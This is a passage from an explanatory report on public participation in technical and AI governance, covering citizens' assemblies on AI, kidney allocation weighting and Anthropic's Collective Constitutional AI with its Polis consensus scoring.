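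Two years later the Court gave the president more control over the agencies. Since 1914 the law had allowed a president to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter in March 2025 because, she was told, her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. The Court overruled a 1935 precedent, and DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that presidents may now remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. But on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the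 Court did not let Trump remove a governor of the Federal Reserve.

The ruling can be defended on democratic grounds, because voters elect the president and not the commissioners, so it makes the regulator more directly accountable to them. But Congress writes the objectives, and the president can now fire a commissioner for following them against his wishes. In Epstein and O'Halloran's terms, this moves the agency's preferences towards the president's, and Congress should respond by giving the agency less discretion. To do that, Congress would have to write more technical detail into the law, which is what it is least equipped to write.

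The ruling also makes it doubtful that Congress could give an AI regulator the protection from dismissal by the president that the Federal Reserve has kept. The authority Aguirre proposes would be independent of the companies but probably not of the White House. Sanders and Casar propose a cabinet department, whose secretary the president could dismiss regardless of the ruling. Their pause would end once the department had its staff and rules, so a president who opposed the pause could appoint people to write permissive rules quickly, and one who favoured it could prolong it by leaving the posts empty.

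## Citizens' assemblies on technical questions

Besides briefing members of parliament, Denmark's technology assessment board held consensus conferences. At the first, in 1987, a panel of lay people questioned experts about gene technology and wrote down what they thought the country should do. The board took the format from American medicine, where panels of specialists met to agree on the merits of a treatment, and replaced the specialists with lay people.

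A panel usually had about 15 members. They spent two weekends learning the basics, writing their questions and helping to choose the experts who would answer them. The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public. The panel heard and cross-examined the experts, then wrote a report. The experts could correct factual errors in the report but not change its conclusions. After the 1987 conference, parliament kept research on genetically modified animals out of its new biotechnology programme, as the panel had advised.

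A citizens' assembly works in much the same way, but it chooses its members by lot and is often larger. A citizens' jury is a small assembly. Organisers in several European countries have tried the method, or something close to it, on AI:

| Where and when | Members | Length | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester and Coventry, 2019 | Two juries of 18 | 5 days each | Should AI explain its decisions, even if that makes them less accurate? |
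| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | 3 weekends | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should Europe focus on for five years? |
| Ireland, 2024 | 24 | 12 weeks, mostly online | Should Ireland use more AI in healthcare? |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | 4 days | None set; members chose five issues |

### From the question to the vote

Whoever pays for an assembly usually writes its question. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 people what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds". Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, object that this question left no room to ask whether Europe should develop virtual worlds at all. They observed both that panel and the Belgian one, which similarly took the development of AI for granted. A welfare agency could limit a jury in the same way by asking how its fraud software should treat claimants, when some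 jurors would rather the agency had no such software.

Organisers choose at random whom to invite, but the recipients decide whether to reply. Belgium's foreign ministry sent 16,200 letters and received 1,170 positive replies, or 7%, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). For the Swiss assembly, the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 people. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for all four days. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 44% of those who filled in the questionnaire had a degree, compared with 49% of the volunteers. A weighted draw brought the figure down to 37.5% among the 40 members.

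Organisers ask about education and can correct for it, but correcting for interest is harder. EPFL suspects that some people ignored its letter because they felt too unfamiliar with AI to respond. Those people, who were the least likely to take part, are the hardest test of whether the public can judge such systems.

The British and Irish juries began with open applications rather than a lottery. The British organisers advertised, mainly on a job website, and chose 36 of the 451 applicants to match the population, including in its views on automation. The Irish jury was open to any adult living in Ireland, as RTÉ reported, and its organisers drew 24 members from 371 applicants. Even the choice of which characteristics to match is political. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, cite a global assembly on climate change whose selection algorithm,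 in the name of fairness, left out the Pacific island states, which are among the places most at risk.

Members then need a briefing. The Belgian organisers deliberately left out how AI works because they saw the citizens' expertise as "social and human, not technological". They began by demonstrating 15 AI applications and asking members what they thought and felt. This follows Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts, but the panel did not accept that division. Its report called for people to understand where an AI system's data comes from and how its developers train it, so that they can examine it critically. Without a common introduction, members relied more on the demonstrations and on a reading list that, according to Petit and Oleart, included books by senior figures at Microsoft and Google DeepMind, as well as dystopian films.

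Cross-examination should reveal what a briefing leaves out, provided the witnesses disagree. The British jurors heard one expert argue for accuracy and another for explanation, along with neutral accounts of the law and the trade-off. The Commission's panel on virtual worlds was less rigorous. Members wrote questions during the first weekend, and experts answered them in a short session at the end, while an improvised-theatre troupe gave comic answers to the same questions.

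Facilitators decide who speaks and for how long. At the Belgian panel, Petit and Oleart saw a moderator cut off a participant who pointed out that a discussion of AI in warfare kept returning to Ukraine and never mentioned Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The expert later addressed the point briefly. Good facilitators are still valuable, because without them the most confident members would do most of the talking.

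Voting rules also affect the result. The Irish jurors rated each proposal on a five-point scale from "Love it" to "Loathe it", and it passed if at least 80% (20 of the 24 jurors) chose "Live with it", the middle answer, or better. A proposal that 20 jurors could merely live with would pass, but one that 19 loved and five disliked would fail, so the rule favours proposals that few jurors dislike. It helps that the jury also produced a minority report, which iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025) mentions. In Belgium, facilitators asked members whether they agreed to put each message in the report. Members could agree to include a message without agreeing with it, which may partly explain why the votes were almost unanimous.

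### What the British jurors chose

The British juries came closest to setting an objective, because they had to give up something they wanted. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned them with a patient safety research centre in Manchester. For each of four uses of AI, jurors chose between a system that was right 75% of the time and explained itself fully, one that was right 85% of the time and explained itself partly, and one that was right 95% of the time and explained nothing. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report the votes of all 36 jurors:

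| Use | 75%, full explanation | 85%, partial | 95%, none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In healthcare, jurors mostly wanted the right answer quickly. One group compared a kidney match to the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time, and an offender could use one to challenge the decision.

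The recruitment votes show that a jury can say roughly how much of one aim it would give up for another. Most jurors would give up part of the explanation for ten more correct decisions in every hundred, but wouldn't give up the rest for another ten. A designer could use this information. But the labels may also have influenced the jurors, since the organisers described the middle system as about as accurate as a human expert.

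The organisers made up the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice. Some specialists think very accurate systems can also be explainable, and the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn* (2019) acknowledges that the jurors may have faced a "false dichotomy". A citizen choosing between the welfare agency's two thresholds is likewise limited to the options presented.

The witnesses also differed between scenarios. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supports stroke survivors. In the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios, they heard from people who would use the software, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Jurors might have cared even more about explanation if they had met a rejected applicant or an offender, or less about it in healthcare if they had met someone with a wrong diagnosis that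 nobody could explain.

Two juries that followed the same programme showed that the result can depend heavily on who the jurors are. They gave similar answers in three scenarios, but on recruitment the Manchester jurors gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. A sponsor who had held only the Coventry jury would have reported a strong preference.

### Whether participants learn enough to judge

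Assemblies rarely test what their members have learned. The Belgian organisers gave out the same questionnaire before and after the panel, but it measured attitudes and had no questions with right answers. Some of the average scores, out of 5, were:

| Statement or question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
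| Citizens chosen by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| I trust the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The organisers say trust rose by 26%, but by their own scores it rose by 46% of the starting value, or 30% of the range from 1 to 5. The rise isn't evidence of learning, since people might trust AI more because they had understood it, because they had spent three weekends with people who worked on it, or because the demonstrations went well.

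The employment score is particularly odd because, by the end, members strongly disagreed that AI threatened jobs, yet in their own report they warned of rising unemployment and cited a forecast that 7% of jobs would disappear. They may have thought governments could deal with the problem, or the questionnaire may not have measured their views well.

What people said is better evidence. Some British jurors worried about the data behind the kidney software. Only patients who are well enough receive a transplant, so hospitals have few records of how sicker patients do after one, and software trained on those records might underestimate sicker patients' chances. Statisticians know this problem well, and the welfare agency's fraud records have it too. The jurors understood it after a few days, without learning how a neural network works.

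Other evidence is less encouraging. On the last weekend of the Commission's panel, a participant asked for a definition of the metaverse, after the group had spent a whole session inside a virtual world. Belgium's panel admitted that it had not reached a fully developed view on AI and the economy, and some members said they knew too little about the subject. They asked for a separate panel on it. The request was sensible, but it suggests that three weekends were too short for a subject as broad as AI.

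Deliberative polls, a related method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, often include a factual quiz at the beginning and end. Participants usually score better the second time, so they do generally learn, but a higher score doesn't show that they know enough to set a threshold. To test this, organisers could ask members to work through a new case. A jury on the fraud software might have to calculate how many more honest people a looser threshold would flag for each extra fraud it caught. If most jurors gave the overall average instead, they would need more time with the evidence.

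### Whether their judgments differ from everyone else's

A citizens' assembly costs more than an opinion poll and adds little to it if members finish with the opinions they brought. When Texan electricity companies held deliberative polls in the late 1990s, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four fifths. Digital Health's *Citizens' juries back opt-out for health data* reports that juries in England on the use of health records voted before, during and after the process, and that many sceptics came to support sharing data for the public's benefit, with proper controls.

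The evidence from the AI cases is thinner. Before the British juries on explanation began, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as the systems improved. In the stroke scenario, 31 jurors chose the system that gave no explanations, including at least 18 of those 23. But automation and explanation are different questions, so these jurors may not have changed their minds about either. Van der Veer and colleagues also compare the jurors with doctors, 88% of whom preferred explainable AI in a survey. Unlike the jurors, the doctors weren't asked to give up accuracy for explanations, and a jury might answer much more like them without that trade-off.

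Switzerland allows a closer comparison, because the organisers surveyed people before choosing members. Respondents could name up to two priorities for AI policy, and they mostly named privacy, ethical guidelines and preventing dangerous AI. Only 9% of answers were for protecting workers. The assembly made work one of its five issues and proposed a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. It also wanted a label for work made by humans, which was not among the survey's options. Some of this difference comes from the format, since the assembly had five issues to choose and each respondent could name at most two priorities.

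In 2026 California collected views through an online programme open to every resident, rather than from a panel chosen by lot. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes: holding AI companies responsible for harm, limiting the effects of AI's resource use on people and the environment, and setting rules for safe use. The Belgian panel reached quite similar conclusions after three weekends. Deliberation seems to add more when aims conflict and members have to decide between them than when people are choosing broad aims, where it seems to add little.

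### Aims, safeguards and technical means

Sorting the recommendations by type shows what these groups can contribute:

| Group | Aims | Safeguards | Technical means |
|---|---|---|---|
| British juries | Accuracy first in healthcare | Explanations that let people challenge a decision | Three systems supplied by the organisers |
| Belgian panel | Help people without replacing them | Treat deepfakes as high-risk; let the EU check training data | Labels on AI images; browser tools to block misuse of personal photos |
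| Irish jury | AI alongside people; fair access | A regulator, a commissioner for complaints, plans for system failures | Health computer systems that work together |
| Swiss assembly | Avoid an "all-AI" world | An independent audit body; authors' right to refuse AI use of their work | A tamper-proof signature for human-made work |

The aims are sincere but mostly too general to guide a designer. Nearly any company could claim that its software meets the Belgian panel's aim of helping people without replacing them. If a system lets one nurse do the work of two, it helps that nurse but replaces her colleague, and the aim doesn't settle whether a hospital should buy it.

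The safeguards the jurors proposed are more useful. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* describes a regulator that would license AI, publish reports on compliance and impose penalties, and a separate commissioner who would handle the public's complaints. The jurors arrived at this rough combination of routine inspection and fire-alarm oversight without a theory of delegation. The Independent reported that they also supported early use of high-quality, low-risk AI tools in hospitals, with people monitoring them.

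The technical proposals are the weakest part. The Swiss assembly suggested that a digital signature, perhaps on a blockchain, could prove that a human had created a work. A signature can prove who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer wrote the text instead of asking a chatbot for it. An engineer could have explained this quickly, so the mistake reflects the expertise available when the members wrote the proposal more than it reflects their ability. An assembly can easily avoid this mistake by stating the aim, that readers should be able to recognise human work, and leaving the method to others.

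For the same reason, a jury on welfare fraud would do best with a narrow question. The agency could show jurors the strict and loose thresholds, let them question an investigator and a claimant who had lost her payments by mistake, and ask how many wrongful flags they would accept to catch one more fraud.

### Whether governments act

No government had to respond to any of the four AI exercises in a set form or by a set date, which limited their effect. The British juries had the clearest effect. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had to write guidance on explaining AI decisions, and van der Veer and colleagues report that the juries' findings informed it. The guidance tells organisations to consider the context, which was the jurors' main message. But the ICO had commissioned the juries to help write that guidance, so the sponsor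 was also the only body that had to act. Ministers have much less use for an unexpected report from an outside organisation.

Belgium's panel met too late to affect the law its members cared about most. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and the panel first met in February 2024. Members were surprised to learn that the law treats deepfakes as a lower risk, and asked for a stricter classification. When Press Club announced the results, it acknowledged a gap between the panel's concerns and the Act, particularly over deepfakes and the environment. Officials promised to pass the panel's messages to politicians, and European and Belgian representatives responded at a closing ceremony. But the organisers had described the panel's views as a message to society as a whole, which makes it hard to say who should have acted on them.

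In February 2025, the Irish jurors sent an open letter asking two ministers to engage with their 25 recommendations. Saintraint (2025), in *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*, reported that month that the government had not yet responded. The Irish parliament's AI committee has since called for a citizens' assembly. In Switzerland, EPFL promised to publicise the proposals and explore how future debates might use them, but this does not commit any public authority to act.

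Assemblies on other subjects have had more influence when politicians agreed beforehand how they would handle the results. Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 citizens and a chair, and parliament had agreed to consider its report. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. After the deliberative polls in Texas, utilities built wind farms and the legislature set a target for renewable energy, though subsidies and falling costs also helped.

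Governments can also use a panel's recommendations selectively. Petit and Oleart found that the Commission's policy paper on virtual worlds, published three months after the panel finished, mostly cited the panel's recommendations where they supported the Commission's own arguments. Requiring governments to reply to every recommendation, and give reasons for each rejection, would make this harder and take little work. An official who had to explain in writing why she rejected a jury's threshold would also be giving part of a system-level justification.

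Interest in the method is still growing. The Commission finished another citizens' panel, on democratic resilience, in November 2026. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of international AI governance. AI companies have also run public-input exercises.

### Deferring to a few

The political theorist Cristina Lafont thinks that giving assemblies power would be undemocratic even if they worked well. As Petit and Oleart quote her, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." She argues that everyone outside the assembly would have to defer blindly to its members.

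The objection becomes stronger as members learn more. An assembly is worth holding because evidence can change its members' minds, but members whose minds change after five days of evidence no longer think like the public they came from. A citizen who disagrees with the 31 jurors on stroke diagnosis can't tell whether the evidence would have persuaded her too. She did not choose the jurors, and she can't vote them out.

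Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who favours giving assemblies real power, replies that elected parliaments require the same deference. Most voters never see the evidence behind a law, and most will never sit in parliament, whereas a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to serve. This is a fair point about access to power, but it doesn't answer the objection about accountability. A legislator has to defend her vote at the next election, while no forum can question jurors about their decision after they go home. Landemore relies on openness and frequent rotation to prevent abuse. These make an assembly harder to corrupt, but they don't let anyone punish it for carelessness.

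Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren defend a more modest role. They think people can treat an assembly as a trusted source of advice, much as Christiano's citizens rely on cues from others who know more. In Oregon, for example, a panel of about 20 voters studies the proposal for several days before some referendums and writes a page of findings and arguments for the official voters' pamphlet. Surveys found that people who read the page knew more about the proposal. They could also read the panel's reasons and still vote the other way, so they didn't have to defer blindly. British Columbia gave an assembly a larger role in 2004, when 160 people designed a new voting system that the whole province then voted on. About 58% supported the change, just short of the 60% it needed.

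Lafont accepts using an assembly to help citizens challenge a policy, or to alert them to a problem they have ignored, as long as the public still makes up its own mind.

Few people would want a referendum on the threshold in a fraud model, so in practice the alternatives to a citizens' jury are an official's decision or a vendor's default setting. Claimants already defer blindly to both, and an advisory jury seems better than either. If the jury recommended accepting no more than six wrongful flags for each extra fraud caught, a minister could agree or explain to parliament why she preferred 11. The jury would make the choice visible, and the minister, whom voters can remove, would still be responsible for it.

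### Who controls the agenda

This defence assumes that the jury's conclusions are its own. Petit and Oleart doubt this of the two panels they watched. They call the panels "citizenwashing", meaning that officials used citizens to make existing policy look democratic. They counted more than 40 experts at the Belgian panel, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and none from trade unions or critical digital-rights groups. After members criticised AI heavily in the early sessions, the organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. This casts further doubt on the rise in trust that the questionnaire recorded.

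They show convincingly that the organisers influenced the process, but they are less convincing when they argue that the Belgian panel mostly followed the EU's policy of investing in AI and paid little attention to social and environmental harm. The panel did ask for more investment and for looser rules on public spending. But it also called AI monopolies a danger to democracy, proposed fines for AI uses that fail an environmental assessment, and suggested exploring a universal basic income, none of which big technology companies had lobbied for. The organisers may have softened the panel's views without controlling them.

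An EPFL professor with an interest in the outcome gave the Swiss assembly its main introduction to AI on the first day and spoke again on the second. One of the assembly's proposals was long-term funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. The professor may not have influenced this proposal, since 57% of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, far more than trusted technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But they could rate only the bias they noticed, and people new to a subject find it hard to notice what an expert has left out.

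Organisers can guard against bias in several ways. For the British juries, an independent panel of three people checked the materials for bias, and the organisers published them. The researchers who analysed the discussions had no part in running them. Denmark let lay panels help choose their experts, which is probably the best protection against biased selection by a sponsor, although beginners may not know whom to ask for. A list of critics as well as supporters would help them.

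Giving members complete freedom makes their conclusions vaguer. The Swiss assembly chose its own issues and produced 20 proposals, many of them calls to promote, encourage or strengthen something. The ICO wrote a narrow question and got an answer it could use. A sponsor could keep the question narrow and let people who distrust the sponsor help write it. For the fraud model, the agency would write the question with a claimants' organisation.

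Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. This independence would rule out the most obvious sponsors, but someone would still have to pay for the assembly, write its question and choose its witnesses. Many of the people who know most about the strongest models work for the companies that build them, and an assembly that excluded these experts would struggle to find out what the models can do.

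## Turning public judgments into weights and written rules

An assembly's recommendations are of little use in software until someone translates them. A scoring system needs numerical weights, while the developers of a chatbot can train it on written rules. Whoever translates the recommendations can unintentionally change their meaning.

### Who should get the next kidney

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney. Each year, a national computer program matches about 15,000 kidneys from dead donors to patients. *Voices in the Code* (2022), by the researcher David Robinson, describes how patients, doctors and officials argued for a decade over the program's rules.

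Lay people had made such choices before. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Washington State, invented a tube that let patients with kidney failure use a dialysis machine indefinitely, but he had only four machines. Doctors decided who was medically suitable, and a committee of lay people chose among those patients. The committee apparently preferred men who earned an income and had families to support, and the public disliked such an informal method. Robinson still finds something honest in the method, because it treated the choice as a moral one that technical experts shouldn't make alone.

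When Congress set up a national matching system in 1984, it called for "established medical criteria", but these contained value judgments too. The early rules gave priority to patients whose proteins matched the donor's, which was supposed to make rejection less likely. The proteins vary somewhat with race and most donors were white, so the rule tended to favour white patients, even though Black Americans suffer kidney failure at about three times the white rate. The evidence that matching helped was weak, except for perfect matches. Robinson thinks doctors were tempted to rely on matching because it spared them an openly moral decision about whose patient should come first. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the system, gradually gave matching less weight.

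By 2003 the rules were also wasting kidneys, because older patients often received kidneys that would outlast them, while younger patients received worn ones and later needed another transplant. The first proposal for a new system was to maximise life-years by giving each kidney to the patient who would gain the most extra years from it. A 25-year-old who would gain 15 years would come before a 60-year-old who would gain five.

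The network held a public meeting on the idea at an airport hotel in Dallas in February 2007. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, was the first speaker who was neither a medical doctor nor a PhD. He and his daughters had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, and he had delayed his own need for a transplant by looking after himself. He argued that under the proposal he would lose his place because he had succeeded. His objection did not depend on knowing how the program predicted survival.

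A separate nonprofit that analyses data for the network then simulated the proposal and found that it would triple the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties and cut the share going to people over 50 by about half. The committee dropped the plan, and Robinson gives much of the credit to the clarity of this forecast.

The next plan would have given the best 20% of kidneys to the 20% of patients with the longest expected survival, and matched the other 80% to patients roughly by age. Its designers wanted to change which kidney each patient received without changing anyone's chance of getting one. A physician writing in MDedge's *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal* thought it much better than maximising life-years, but still expected it to move transplants from older patients to younger ones. According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), federal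 officials objected that using age so explicitly would violate the Age Discrimination Act, and the committee gave up this plan too.

The rule that took effect on 4 December 2014 kept the special treatment of the best 20% of kidneys and went back to allocating the rest mostly by waiting time. *Tragic Choices and Moral Compromise* explains that efficiency and equality both matter in allocating kidneys, that nobody can fully satisfy both, and that it would be wrong to abandon either. The 2014 rule favors efficiency for the best kidneys, where it matters most, and comes closer to equality for the others.

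The clearest measured effect came from a change that was not central to the debate. A patient's waiting time used to begin when a hospital put them on the list, which favoured those with good access to doctors. The new rule counts from the day a patient starts to need dialysis. After 2014, the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly. Other changes began on the same day, so the waiting-time rule may not account for all of the improvement. Some of the gain was also bound to be temporary, since patients with years of uncounted dialysis could move up the list only once.

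Robinson describes the result as "earned, mutual acquiescence" rather than consensus. In his account, participants heard each other out for years, changed their minds about what was reasonable and accepted a compromise they had helped to make. They had advantages that few other groups would have. Dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week among medical staff, some activists were patients of the doctors who wrote the policy, and everyone could argue from the same simulations. Even so, patients with time and good medical care were the most likely to attend meetings, and people whom no doctor had ever put on the list were the least likely.

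The debate also largely overlooked geography. The network divided the country into zones and offered organs first within the donor's zone. For kidneys, the median wait in some groups of states was more than twice that in others, and a patient's zone affected her chances more than any other factor that wasn't supposed to matter. Robinson read thousands of pages of records and found hardly any discussion of this. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a donor's lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone there who needed it less. Within days the network replaced the lung zones with circles around each donor's hospital, and it later did the same for kidneys.

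### From comparisons to weights

In December 2018 the network's board decided to stop sorting patients into classes. Under the old rules, a patient just outside a boundary ranked below everyone inside it, however sick she was. OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* describes the replacement, continuous distribution, which gives each patient points for medical urgency, likely survival after the transplant, biological traits that make a match hard to find, access to care, and how efficiently the organ can reach her. Her total score determines her rank, so living slightly further away lowers her score by only a few points.

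A composite score makes the weights explicit, and someone has to choose them. One method is to work backwards from the existing rules. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* looked for weights that would rank patients much as the old lung policy did. These weights show how much each factor counted under that policy, though perhaps no one had decided that it should count that much. They don't show how much each factor should count, and they leave out factors that the old policy ignored, such as a patient's height.

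For the second question the lung committee explored the analytic hierarchy process, which asks people to compare factors two at a time. The network has since put such comparisons to the public for kidneys as well. Suppose a participant thinks urgency is twice as important as survival, survival three times as important as access, and urgency four times as important as access. Her first two answers imply that urgency is six times as important as access, so she has contradicted herself slightly. The method smooths this out by multiplying each factor's three ratios (counting 1 for the comparison with itself), taking the cube root, and scaling the results to add up to 100%:

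| Factor | Ratio to urgency, survival, access | Cube root of product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1, 2, 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2, 1, 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Access | 1/4, 1/3, 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

The organisers then combine all the participants' weights. Participants do not need to know how doctors predict survival, so this is a promising way to consult people who do not understand how a system works.

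But a weight means little until someone sets the scale. Suppose survival is worth up to 25 points. If the scale runs from zero to five years, each extra year earns a patient five points, but if it runs to ten, each year earns only two and a half. Experts could therefore halve the effect of the public's judgment without changing the weight. Participants face the same problem when asked whether survival is more important than urgency. The answer depends on whether the patients differ by ten years of survival or by two months, and participants who aren't told have to guess.

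The lung score came into use in March 2023, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. It gives 25 points each to urgency, survival and access, 15 to biological disadvantages and 10 to efficiency. Committees proposed these numbers after seeing simulations, and the board approved them, so the public's comparisons were advisory. Later that year the network changed the points for blood type because patients with type O were getting fewer lungs than expected. Neither the participants nor the committee could easily have foreseen this shortfall by comparing factors in the abstract.

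Work on kidneys has taken much longer. The committee started in 2020 and has published a concept paper, two updates and several requests for feedback, most recently OPTN's *Efficiency and Utilization in Kidney and Pancreas Continuous Distribution Request for Feedback*. Judging from these papers, the 2014 rules still apply, except that circles have replaced the zones. In March 2026 the network's board was temporarily unable to conduct official business and had to put off a formal approval until April (OPTN, 2026). Consultation on the lung score may be weakening too. In February the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote that they had seen no timetable for proposed changes to the score, and asked when the public could comment.

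### Asking the public to write a constitution

Developers have traditionally taught chatbots how to behave by paying workers to compare pairs of answers, then training the model to produce the kind the workers prefer. Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, replaces many of these workers with a model that compares answers according to a written principle, such as "choose the response that least invades privacy". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this makes a model's values much easier for the public to understand and debate, because a list of principles is easier to read than thousands of workers' choices. The public can also write some of the principles.

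*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's attempt to do this with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but they couldn't match for race with the survey company's tools. They also excluded anyone who had not recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had produced a lot of spam. The filter probably removed many of the people who understood AI least, although it didn't test technical knowledge.

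Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could write one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

The researchers kept 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, along with suggestions they could not implement through a constitution, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which the model had no means of doing. Removing that statement was sensible on technical grounds, but people might have wanted to discuss the policy, and no one learned how many would have supported it.

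### How Polis measures agreement

To choose among the 275, the researchers used a score that Polis calculates for each statement. Polis first divides participants into opinion groups according to how they voted. Within each group it estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement:

(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The score is the product of these estimates across the groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and stop a few votes from having too much effect. If only four people in each of two groups see a statement and all eight agree, it scores (5/6) × (5/6), or 0.69, so a late statement starts at a disadvantage.

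Suppose one group has 98 voters and another has 18:

| Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Total support | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 of 98 | 11 of 18 | 86% | 90/100 × 12/20 | 0.54 |
| 97 of 98 | 1 of 18 | 84% | 98/100 × 2/20 | 0.098 |

In an ordinary vote, these statements would be almost equally popular. But the first statement's Polis score is more than five times as high, because most of the small group supports it. The Project, which maintains Polis, designed the score this way to prevent a "tyranny of the majority".

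A principle needs the majority's agreement to enter the public constitution, but a minority can block it if Polis recognises that minority as a group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is therefore only half right to describe the constitution as a kind of majority rule. A small religious community, for example, could probably block a rule that insulted it but would have almost no chance of adding a rule that only it cared about.

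The score also depends on how the software divides people into groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no single right way to do this. If 85% of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.72 with two groups but 0.61 with three, even if everyone's votes stay the same. A minority that the software places inside a larger group loses its protection altogether.

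There are other reasonable ways to define common ground. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, takes the lowest approval rate in any group instead of multiplying them. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, show how this can reverse a result. Imagine groups of 70 and 30 people, and two statements that 60 people each support:

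| Supporters in group of 70 | Supporters in group of 30 | Product of rates (Polis) | Lowest rate (Remesh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Remesh ranks the first statement higher because 60% of each group supports it. Polis ranks the second higher, although most of the large group does not support it, because everyone in the small group does. The small correction for few votes doesn't affect the order. Either choice is defensible, but few participants would know that the software had made it for them.

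Blair and colleagues mainly object that both platforms rely on a single division of the public. To score a statement, they would instead divide people by their votes on each of the other statements in turn, measure how well the statement unites the two sides each time, and average the results. In their tests on real votes, this method was much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method. Someone would still have to choose between the two measures they recommend, which reflect different ideas of what it means to unite people.

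### From 275 statements to a trained model

Polis found two opinion groups among Anthropic's participants, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then had to choose how high a statement's score for agreement across the groups had to be for it to be included. They counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic already used, and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. The lowest-scoring statement included had a score of 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if both agree equally. They wanted the documents to be similar in length so that training would be more likely to work. That was reasonable, but it meant that the company's existing document determined how much of the public's input was included.

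They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The result had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

As a side effect, merging statements changed how much influence each idea had. In this kind of training, an idea generally has more influence if it appears in several principles. Anthropic's own constitution, for example, uses the word "harmless" six times. The researchers didn't want to favour an idea just because several participants had happened to submit it, so they removed the repetition from the public's version. That avoids an arbitrary weighting, but it also gives being "least scary" as much weight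 as not threatening humanity.

They trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 (± 9) | 8 (± 9) |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 (± 9) | 22 (± 9) |

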